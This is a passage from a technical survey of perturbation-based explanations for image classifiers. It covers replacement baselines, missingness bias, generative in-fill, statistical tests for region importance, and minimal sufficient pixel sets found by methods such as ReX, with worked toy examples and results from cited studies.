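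The same thing happens in photographs when the baseline resembles the object. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this baseline blindness and give the example of a dark ski mask whose pixels get almost no credit against a black baseline. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight ways of choosing a replacement colour for a picture of a band-aid, including black, the image mean and the mean of the neighbouring regions, but none made the band-aid the most important region.

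Blur has a similar weakness, because it barely changes areas that were already uniform and preserves large shapes. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs. ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Removal as an average over replacements

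A single replacement is arbitrary, so one can average the output over many. Let S be the pixels that stay and R the pixels that go. In the marginal version, the replacements X_R come from the dataset regardless of what the rest of the picture contains:

F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

In the conditional version, they come only from pictures that agree with the pixels that stay:

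F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_S = x_S)

If R covers a dog's ear, the marginal version may put a piece of beach there, while the conditional version puts in whatever usually appears next to such a head, often another ear. No dataset contains enough photographs with exactly the same remaining pixels, so a generative model has to approximate the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues note that SHAP, a popular attribution method, is defined with the conditional version, while its implementation, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal one.

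The 80 images from the previous section show how far the versions can diverge. The pixel x3 was 1 in all 40 images with an object and in half of the other 40, so it is 1 in 75% of the images. Here is what happens when we remove x3 from the picture with every pixel at 1:

| Replacement for x3 | Average f | Drop in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 1.5 | 0.5 |
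| Drawn from all 80 images (marginal) | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Drawn from images with the same other pixels (conditional) | 2 | 0 |

The conditional drop is 0 because x5 is still 1. In these images x5 is 1 only if there is an object, and then x3 must be 1 too, so we can infer the removed pixel from the remaining ones.

The conditional version can also give credit to a pixel that f does not contain. If we keep only x5 and draw the other four pixels from images in which x5 is 1, the average of f is 2. If we draw them from all 80 images, it is 1.5. Keeping x5 therefore raises the conditional average by 0.5 and leaves the marginal average unchanged. The marginal version better shows how f uses each pixel. The conditional version mixes this with correlations between pixels, but it avoids combinations that never occur in the data.

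### The effect of the mask itself

Avoiding such combinations matters because training does not determine how a network behaves on them. A network trained on ordinary photographs was never trained on images of a dog with a grey square on its face. If the probability of "dog" falls, the square may have hidden something the network was using, or the network may have responded to the square itself.

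In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, ResNet-50 classified an image as a freight car with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically and named it missingness bias. They divided ImageNet pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a picture of a flatworm with randomly blacked-out patches as a crossword puzzle, which the altered picture somewhat resembled. The predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first. By the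 time a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels mostly had little relation in meaning to the original.

This bias carries over into explanations. LIME is an attribution method that divides a picture into regions, masks random combinations of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions. The rankings from two colours agreed hardly more than two random rankings would. When they then blacked out the top-ranked regions, the prediction changed no sooner with LIME's ranking for the network than with a ranking made for a different network, or a random one.

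Masking may also fail to remove the evidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, since a network can use the masking pattern. It can also use the outline of a masked object. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the bird-shaped holes in four ways. Inception v3, a convolutional network, still recognised the right kind of bird in 26.4% of the pictures filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with in-fill and 4.4% with noise. Some of this accuracy may come from the background, since certain birds live on water, but the background was the same in all four cases.

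### Filling the gap with plausible content

Chang and colleagues proposed solving this by filling in the removed pixels with a generative model. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws many masks from these probabilities and fills the gaps in each. It then adjusts the probabilities to find a small region that preserves the class.

The replacements were compared using the saliency metric, which tests how well a small crop of the picture supports the class. To compute it, one crops the smallest box around the selected pixels, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the network on it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the class, so lower is better. Shares below 5% count as 5%. For example, a box that covers a quarter of the picture and gets a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69.

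On 50,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet, FIDO scored 0.836 with the dataset mean, 0.766 with blur, 0.728 with random colours and −0.021 with the best generative model (lower is better). But the box around the selected pixels missed the object's true position in 57.0% of pictures with generative in-fill, compared with 50.8% to 53.1% with the three simple replacements. Chang and colleagues did not expect a close match, because FIDO selects a few informative pixels while people draw boxes around whole objects.

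Agarwal and Nguyen added the generative model DeepFill to three existing methods: sliding a patch across the picture, LIME, and MP2, which grows a region until hiding it reduces the class's probability to chance level. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and lower is better for every score. The deletion score is the average probability of the class as pixels are set to zero in order of importance.

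| Method and replacement | Localisation error | Deletion score | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| Sliding patch, in-fill | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.312 |
| LIME, grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| LIME, in-fill | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| MP2, in-fill | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.054 |

In-fill helped every time, though some of the gains were small. A box around the whole picture would have had a localisation error of about 39%, no worse than the sliding patch with in-fill. The deletion score can also be criticised for the problem that motivated the study, because it sets pixels to zero and so gives the network unnatural pictures.

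Realism may not have caused the gains. Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between masked and real pictures in the features of Inception v3. The distance was 30.5 when each region was replaced with its mean colour, as LIME usually does, and 56.5 with DeepFill, so the generated pictures were less realistic by this measure. With a newer model, LaMa, the distance was 6.7. On 100 pictures, LIME with LaMa had an average saliency metric of −1.82 at its best setting, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME.

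The two studies disagree about whether in-fill makes LIME's maps more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times with different random masks and found that in-fill made the maps more alike. Lindl and colleagues ran it ten times and compared the order of the top ten regions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, ordinary LIME scored 0.89, LIME with LaMa in-fill 0.85 and LIME with DeepFill in-fill 0.72. The studies used different measures of agreement, numbers of masks and replacement colours. Lindl and colleagues suggest that in-fill adds variation because what fills a gap depends on which other regions are missing.

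### When in-fill restores the evidence

A good generative model can undo the removal. When Agarwal and Nguyen replaced part of the freight car with in-fill, the model completed the car, and the classifier's probability for "freight car" rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.840. Judged by that change, the replaced part had no importance.

Lindl and colleagues found the same problem in a picture of rose hips. The mask did not quite cover the fruits, and LaMa rebuilt them from the leftover edges. When they widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa filled the space with background and the network's confidence dropped sharply. But a wider mask also removes parts of neighbouring regions. Across the 100 pictures, widening the mask by three pixels gave the best average result, and widening it by eight gave a worse result than not widening it.

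Wider masks cannot solve the problem completely. In the 80 images, conditional removal always set x3 back to 1, and a better generative model would have done the same, because the other pixels determine x3. The more predictable a region is from its surroundings, the smaller its conditional effect, however much the network relies on it. A drop of 0 after in-fill therefore means that the region added nothing to what the rest of the picture implied.

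One way to keep an in-fill from restoring what was removed is to decide in advance what should appear in the gap. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. An in-fill restricted to healthy tissue cannot put the lesion back, but it shows only how the classifier's output would change if the tissue were healthy.

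In-fill also works less well when little of the picture remains. Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the birds in 50 photographs and used DeepFill to fill in the rest, which put feathers and beaks in the background. FIDO has to fill such large gaps when it searches for a small region that preserves the class, and Agarwal and Nguyen attribute its weaker results in their tests to this.

### Adapting the network to masks

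Another reply to the objection is to include masked pictures in the training data. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then changed much less often when patches were missing. But the retrained network has different weights and may rely on different features, so its explanations do not necessarily apply to the original. Someone who plans to use the retrained network anyway does not have this problem.

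*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the network's class scores without changing the network. The method, MCal, multiplies the scores z by a matrix W and adds a vector b. It fits W and b so that the corrected scores for a masked picture, Wz + b, predict the class that the network assigned to the full picture. This can, for example, lower a "crossword puzzle" score that masks tend to inflate. However, MCal fits the scores to that same class even when the mask covers the whole object, so the correction could also shrink some real effects of masking.

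Vision transformers offer a third option, because they can run on an incomplete set of patches. Jain and colleagues dropped patches from the input to ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and its predictions stayed stable even when large parts of the picture were missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked pictures that transformers classify correctly when the masked patches are dropped, but that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Convolutional networks cannot drop patches, because their filters need a continuous grid.

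### A test of generative baselines

Kavak and Wachinger examined generative replacements in integrated gradients, an attribution method that gradually transforms a baseline image into the picture and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The baseline is usually black. Newer versions use a generative model to produce a baseline for each picture and a curved path from that baseline to the picture. Their developers have reported large improvements.

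Those versions change both the path and the baseline, so Kavak and Wachinger tested each change separately, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, PVT-v2, on three collections of photographs. Replacing the curved path with a straight one gave better results for one generative model and mixed results for the other. Shuffling the generated baselines among the pictures improved the deletion score in all 12 comparisons, so a baseline made for a particular picture had no advantage.

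They then dropped the generative model and started from random noise. The average deletion score was 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.136 and 0.156 with the two generative models, and 0.127 with a single noise image. Averaging over 16 noise images lowered it to 0.090 but took 16 times as much computation. Most of the improvement therefore came from abandoning the black baseline.

These results concern baselines for a whole picture, not gaps in an otherwise intact one. When Chang and colleagues filled gaps, random colours did much worse than in-fill on the saliency metric. But these results still show why a generative method needs to be compared with noise as well as with black, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the generative model contributed anything.

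### Testing whether a region has an effect

Different in-fills of the same gap give different outputs, so a drop after one in-fill may be due to chance. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) treats removal as a statistical test. Such a test starts by assuming that there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption if it would make the observations too unlikely.

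They could not simply take "the output does not depend on this region" as the null hypothesis. Almost any change to a pixel alters a network's output in some decimal place, so that hypothesis would always be false. Theirs compares the output on the real picture, f(X), with the output after in-fill, f(X̃). It holds that for every value u,

P(f(X) > u) ≤ P(f(X̃) > u)

The null hypothesis is that a region's real content is no more likely than the in-fill to produce a high output. The region counts as important if the test rejects this hypothesis.

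Burns and colleagues present two procedures. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) works as follows:

1. Record the output t on the real picture.
2. Fill the region K times and record the output each time.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of in-fills with an output of at least t) / (K + 1).
4. Repeat this for every region and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values.

If one of 99 in-fills gives an output of at least t, p is 0.02. The correction limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of N regions, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/N, where α is the target rate, and selects the i regions with the smallest p-values. For four regions and a target of 0.2, the limits are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60, the first two regions are selected.

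The IRT provably controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, but it needs many in-fills per region. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) uses only one in-fill per region and measures how far the output falls. It uses the cases where the output rises instead to estimate how many of the falls are due to chance, much as the knockoff methods do.

The OSFT has the same guarantee only if the differences for all regions are independent, which is doubtful for regions of one picture. For independent pictures with up to N regions each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker limit of Nα. They applied the OSFT to 222 hand-drawn boxes in 50 pictures with α = 0.2. At least one picture must have had five or more boxes, so the limit was at least 1 and guaranteed nothing. In simulations with the same α, the actual rate was at most 0.14 for the IRT and 0.21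 for the OSFT.

Both tests can miss many important inputs. In one simulation, the inputs were correlated and mattered only in pairs, such as x3 and x4. The IRT found none of the important inputs, and the OSFT found at most 2.5% of them.

On Inception v3, the OSFT selected 72 of the 222 boxes. In a picture of two impalas, the network gave "impala" a probability of 0.904. Replacing the left animal lowered this to 0.898, and replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307. The OSFT selected only the right one, while LIME selected only the left. In a picture of an airship, to which the network gave a probability of 0.970, the OSFT selected the airship but also a piece of empty sky, because an unrealistic in-fill there had lowered the probability to 0.811. The test can only show that the real content and the in-fill affect the output differently, so a bad in-fill can make any region seem important.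 Even moving the boxes by one pixel changed the selection somewhat. On average, 75% of the boxes that appeared in either of two selections appeared in both.

Since both procedures replace one region while leaving the rest of the picture intact, they miss substitutes. They would never select x1 or x2 in the picture with every pixel at 1. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, allow other regions to be missing too. For a region j and any set C of other regions, their null hypothesis is that

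f(X̃ with C and j kept) has the same distribution as f(X̃ with only C kept)

where X̃ has random replacements everywhere else. If C contains all the other regions, this procedure is the same as the IRT.

The average difference between these two outputs is an effect size, and the Shapley value of region j is a weighted average of the effect sizes over all sets C. The p-value measures something else, namely how often the replacements alone do as well as the real content. Suppose the output on the full picture is 0.8 and we fill each of three regions 100 times:

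| Outputs after in-fill | Average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All about 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Half 0.5, half 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| All about 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The first two regions have the same effect size, but only the first consistently raises the output. The third raises it as consistently as the first, but by a negligible amount. Telling the three apart requires both the effect size and the consistency.

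Teneggi and colleagues prove that, for outputs between 0 and 1, an effect size of γ implies an expected p-value of at most 1 − γK/(K + 1). This limit is loose, because γ has to exceed 0.95 to guarantee an expected p-value below 0.05. Smaller positive effects can occur with either high or low p-values.

They illustrated the method with a ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network, trained to detect an infectious type of cell in blood smears. They divided each picture into quarters, so each quarter had eight possible sets C. When only one quarter contained infected cells, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight p-values were near 0. When two quarters contained them, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of these, the test rejected the null hypothesis for all four sets without the other infected quarter and for none of the four sets with it. x1 depends on x2 in the same way. They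 filled the missing quarters with values from the average training image. Because this replacement is the same in every draw, the p-values reflect only whether the output fell, not how much it varies between plausible replacements.

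## Pixel sets that are sufficient or necessary for a decision

Since x1 and x2 can substitute for each other, it makes sense to look for whole sets of pixels that settle the decision. For a given picture and baseline, a set can have either or both of these properties:

- It is sufficient if the decision stays the same when every pixel outside the set takes its baseline value.
- It is necessary if the decision changes when every pixel in the set takes its baseline value and the others stay as they are.

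A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer pixels. The same definitions apply to necessary sets. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can have more pixels than a smallest one.

In the five-pixel picture with every pixel at 1 and a baseline of 0, f reaches 2 only if x3, x4 and at least one of x1 and x2 remain. Writing {1,3,4} for the set of x1, x3 and x4, the sets are:

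| Property | Minimal sets | Smallest sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| Necessary | {3}, {4}, {1,2} | {3}, {4} |
| Both | {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} | {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |

The set {1,2} is a minimal necessary set because removing either pixel alone leaves the decision unchanged. It is not a smallest necessary set, because {3} and {4} are necessary sets with only one pixel each. The set {1,3,4} is necessary as well as sufficient, since f falls to 1 without it.

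A set of pixels can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Suppose the classifier detected an object whenever f reached 1. Then x1 alone would be sufficient, but removing it would not change the decision. The smallest sets that are both sufficient and necessary would be {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, because at least three pixels must be removed to bring f below 1.

These definitions work best when the classifier decides that something is present. If f classifies a picture as "no object", the empty set is sufficient, because the picture with every pixel set to 0 already gets that label. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, met this problem in convolutional networks that look for brain tumours and skin cancer. They consider masking less informative when the network finds no tumour, since there is nothing to locate.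 For such scans, they instead used pixel values from sufficient sets in other scans to alter a small area until the network reported a tumour.

### Why exact search is impractical

A photograph has far too many subsets of pixels to try them all, and even checking one proposed set is hard. A single run of the network shows whether the set is sufficient, but showing that it is minimal means ruling out all its smaller subsets, and a set of 20 pixels has more than a million.

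*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. Finding a smaller sufficient set disproves minimality, but no method can confirm minimality efficiently in every case unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

If showing more of a picture could never undo a decision, we could easily check whether a sufficient set of pixels contains a smaller sufficient set. A classifier with this property is called monotone, and f is an example. With a monotone classifier, if any smaller part of a 20-pixel set is sufficient, then at least one of the 20 sets made by removing a single pixel is also sufficient. Checking the 20-pixel set would therefore take only 20 runs, one for each of those sets.

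Real image classifiers are not monotone. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels sufficient for ResNet50 to classify a picture as a ladybug. When they restored a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the full picture, the label was "ladybug" again. Practical methods therefore search for sets that are sufficient but only approximately minimal.

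### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start with the full picture and remove the least useful pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ for the output, such as a probability of 0.9. The method then works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, record the output, and restore the pixel.
2. Mask for good the pixel whose absence left the highest output.
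3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order and stop as soon as the output reaches τ.

The procedure resembles the Backward Dropping Algorithm, but it uses the network's output on one picture instead of a score for a whole dataset. Here is a run on the five-pixel picture with τ = 2, in which ties go to the pixel with the lowest number:

| Pixels left | f without x1 | f without x2 | f without x3 | f without x4 | f without x5 | Masked |
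|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | x5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | x2 |
| 3, 4 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | x3 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 | – | x4 |

Restoring x4, x3 and x2 raises f to 0, 1 and 2, so the method returns {2,3,4}. A search that started from the empty picture and always added the most useful pixel would do worse, because with the same rule for ties it would add x1, x2, x3 and x4.

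The method keeps masking until no pixels are left, because the output can fall below τ and later rise above it again. But it can still miss a smaller set that keeps the output above τ. Suppose τ is 0.9 and a picture has three pixels, a, b and c. All three together give 0.95, a alone gives 0.92, b and c together give 0.8, and every other combination gives less than 0.8. The method masks a first, since this leaves the highest output, so it never tests a alone and returns all three pixels. It guarantees only that removing any single pixel from the returned set would bring the output below τ.

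To find more sets, Carter and colleagues mask each set they find and repeat the search on the remaining pixels, until those no longer reach τ. The sets together are therefore necessary, unless they cover the whole picture. But the sets can't share pixels. In the five-pixel picture, the search ends after {2,3,4} because x1 and x5 alone give f = 1, so it never finds {1,3,4}.

With p pixels, the first round runs the network p times, the second p − 1 times, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 runs to find one set. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 1,024 pixels and so needs about 525,000 runs. An input to Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels and needs about 4 billion.

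Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the search practical for larger pictures by replacing the trial runs with gradients. One gradient calculation estimates how masking each pixel would change the output. Their batched version masks the k pixels that seem least useful, recalculates the gradient and repeats, so a picture with p pixels needs about p/k gradient calculations. With k = 100, Inception v3 needs about 900, and a batch of 32 pictures takes one to two minutes.

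The sets are still sufficient, because the method checks the output as it restores the pixels, but they may be larger than necessary. In the five-pixel picture, the gradient is zero for x1, x2 and x5. With k = 2, the method could mask x1 and x2 together, then x3 and x5, and finally x4. Restoring these batches in reverse order gives f = 0, then 1, and then 2 only when all five pixels are back, so the method would return the whole picture, including x5.

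### Masks that preserve or destroy the score

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let pixels be partly removed, so that gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. Their mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). If Φ(x; m) is the picture after masking and f_c the network's output for class c, the deletion version minimises

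λ Σ (1 − m_u) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

where the sum runs over all pixels u. The first term penalises the amount removed, and the second is the remaining score. The preservation version looks for a small region that keeps the score high, by minimising

λ Σ m_u − f_c(Φ(x; m))

The weight λ affects which pixels the mask selects. If each mask value in the five-pixel picture has to be 0 or 1, the best deletion at λ = 0.6 removes only x3 or x4, for a total of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. At λ = 0.3, it removes x1, x2 and one of x3 and x4, for a total of 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. The preservation version at λ = 0.6 keeps only x1 or x2. This leaves f at 1, so the selected pixel is not sufficient for the decision. The formula trades the score against the size of the region and does not require the decision to stay the same. If mask values can lie between 0 and 1, one also has to choose a cut-off to turn the mask into a set, and then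 check that set on the network.

Extremal Perturbation does not require choosing λ. It fixes the area of the mask and looks for the highest-scoring mask of that size, then searches for the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score. In the five-pixel picture, the best score is 1 with two pixels and 2 with three, so the method would select {1,3,4} or {2,3,4}. In the test described earlier, it often found only one of two sufficient patches.

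Optimisation can also exploit weaknesses in the network. When Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks for GoogLeNet without further restrictions, one mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another put sharp patterns in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. To prevent this, they made three changes:

- They learned a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it smoothly.
- They added a penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values.
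- They shifted the picture by up to three pixels at random during optimisation, so that the mask could not depend on exact positions.

These restrictions favour smooth regions, which are easier to recognise. But if the network needs only a few scattered pixels, a smooth region will also include unnecessary ones.

An advantage of masks is that one can check them by editing the picture. Another method had highlighted the rear bumper in a picture of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

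### Ranking pixels by causal responsibility

Chockler and colleagues developed ReX, a tool that needs only the network's predicted class, not its gradients. It is based on a causal measure called responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no minimal sufficient set contains it. In the five-pixel picture, x1 to x4 each have a responsibility of 1/3 and x5 has 0. This measure gives a nonzero score to all four pixels that can contribute to the decision, which removing pixels one at a time does not.

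Calculating exact responsibilities is intractable too, so ReX estimates them with larger pieces of the picture:

1. Divide the picture into four rectangles at random.
2. Run the network on every combination of rectangles, with the others masked.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest combination that contains it and preserves the class. A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets 1, and two that are only sufficient together get 1/2 each.
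4. Divide the rectangles of a successful combination into four again and repeat. If a combination has two rectangles, keep one intact while dividing the other.
5. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results for each pixel.
7. Add pixels to a masked picture in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

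The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, not its square. ReX takes about six seconds per picture. The shortcut works if the most important pixels lie in important rectangles, but it can fail if a few important pixels lie among many irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues report that they did not encounter this failure in practice.

Cutting the ranking in step 7 can include unnecessary pixels even when the ranking is perfect. In the five-pixel picture, x1 to x4 are tied. If ReX adds them in numerical order, it returns {1,2,3,4}, although it could leave out x1 or x2. It returns a minimal set only if one of those two comes last of the four.

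Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by cutting off each method's ranking of pixels in the same way. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet picture that each method needed to preserve the class. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. Grad-CAM builds a heat map from the activity and gradients in a late layer, and RISE averages the network's output over random masks.

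| Ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX produced the smallest sets on all three networks, but it is the only method in the table designed to find small sets. A large set for another method, such as integrated gradients, shows that the method's ranking is a poor guide to which pixels are sufficient against this baseline. It does not show that the method's attributions are wrong.

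### Complete sets and the network's confidence

A set of pixels that preserves the class may do so with very low confidence. ResNet50 classified one picture of a washbasin correctly with a probability of 0.6. It also classified a small sufficient set of that picture's pixels as a washbasin, but with a probability of only 0.04. That can still be the highest of 1,000 probabilities if the remainder is divided among many other classes.

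Kelly and Chockler therefore added further definitions. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both. A δ-complete set must also reach at least δ times the original confidence. A 1-complete set must match the original confidence exactly, which in their software means to four decimal places. Adjustment pixels are the pixels that turn a δ-complete set into a 1-complete set.

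To find a δ-complete set, the algorithm goes down ReX's pixel ranking and moves pixels one at a time from the original picture to a masked one. It stops when the classifier gives the masked picture the original class with enough confidence and gives what is left of the original picture a different class.

For the washbasin, the δ-complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and ResNet50 classified the rest of the picture as a toilet seat. Adding adjustment pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6 and produced a 1-complete set that covered 82% of the picture. ResNet50 also classified the adjustment pixels alone as a washbasin, so pixels that support a class by themselves can still reduce its probability when combined with others.

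The label a classifier gives after a complete set is removed can show which classes those pixels helped it tell apart. In a picture of a colobus monkey, removing an area around the muzzle changed ResNet50's label to "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle was necessary for telling colobus monkeys from guenons, but the network could still recognise a monkey without it.

Kelly and Chockler measured these sets on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNet, and on Swin-T, a transformer. With ReX's ranking, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average, while 1-complete sets covered about 53%. With the rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, 1-complete sets covered 54% and 59%. The pixels that reproduce a label are thus a small part of those that reproduce the network's exact confidence in it, and a selection of 4% does little to explain why the network was 60% confident rather than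 90%.

### One picture, many minimal sets

An image can have many minimal sufficient sets, none containing another, so even a perfect search might not produce a unique answer. For example, if any five of ten pixels are enough for the classifier's decision but no four are, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets, all the same size. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows that the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

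In one of their examples, ResNet50 classified a picture of a tennis player as "racket". Two sufficient sets included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only the first set would conclude that the network had recognised the racket, and would miss that it also classifies part of the shorts as a racket.

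Shitole, Li and colleagues (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020) searched systematically for multiple sufficient sets in the 50,000 pictures of ImageNet's validation set, using a VGG network. They divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and counted a set of patches as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original probability. Their beam search starts with the patches that a heat map ranks highest, tries adding other patches to each, and keeps at most the 15 best combinations at each step.

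For 80% of the pictures, the search found a minimal set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the picture's area. With ten patches chosen by Grad-CAM or I-GOS (a method that optimises a mask), only about half of the pictures reached the threshold.

The number of different sets is less certain. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per picture when the sets share no patches, and 4.51 when any two may share one. But they also report that 79% of pictures had only one set under the first rule and 59% under the second. These figures are inconsistent, because the percentages for the first rule imply an average of about 1.2, not 1.87. The percentages still show that some pictures have several separate sufficient regions, but not that the average is about two. Both rules also leave out sets that overlap more, so they would count {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}, which share two pixels, as one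 set.

The structured attention graph displays several sets, starting with up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set it shows the smaller sets made by removing one patch, with the network's probability for each, and it continues until the probability falls below 40%. For {1,3,4}, the next level would be {3,4}, {1,4} and {1,3}, each with f = 1. A reader can see that all three pixels are needed together, which a heat map with equal brightness at all three would not show.

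In a user study, 60 students answered ten questions. Each question showed two copies of a picture with different parts covered, and students had to choose the copy in which the network would be more confident of the original class. Students with attention graphs answered 8.6 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and an expected 5 for guessing. Another 40 students used either a version without the graph or a version without the feature that highlighted relevant sets when they clicked on an answer. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version.

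The graph suits these questions because it lists the network's confidence for partly covered versions of the same picture. The study therefore shows that people can use the graph to predict the effect of covering other parts of that picture. The study did not test whether they could predict the network's behaviour on new pictures. Students also took longer to read the graphs than the heat maps.

Chockler and colleagues (2023) criticise the 90% threshold. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 on the full image, a set of pixels that gives "dog" 0.27 counts as sufficient even if it gives "cat" 0.4. They instead require that the original class remain the most probable, which rules this out but allows sets like the washbasin's, where the confidence is 0.04. Requiring both would avoid both problems but produce larger sets.

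Comparing networks is also harder when a picture has several sufficient sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX on 15 networks and took only the highest-ranked set for each picture. On a picture of a seashell, ResNet152's set was in a completely different place from those of the other networks they show. The other networks may also have had lower-ranked sufficient sets in that place, in which case they could have recognised the shell from there too.

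A minimal sufficient set is therefore usually only one of several possible explanations. It shows that its pixels are enough for the decision, but not that the network used only those pixels. If one can find all the minimal sufficient sets, two summaries are more informative than any single set. The first lists the pixels that appear in every set, here x3 and x4, which the decision requires. The second lists the pixels that appear in at least one set, here x1 to x4, which can contribute to the decision. For monotone classifiers, the pixels in the first list are exactly those that are necessary on their own.

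Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, describe a whole class using many minimal sufficient sets from each picture. They translate the regions in these sets into parts such as "head" and "wing", then look for a short list of combinations of parts that covers most pictures of the class. This avoids averaging over locations, because a bird's head counts as a head wherever it appears. But they note that the same combination may also hold for other classes, so a rule with "head" and "wing" doesn't explain how the network tells one bird from another.

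### Sufficient under every possible filling

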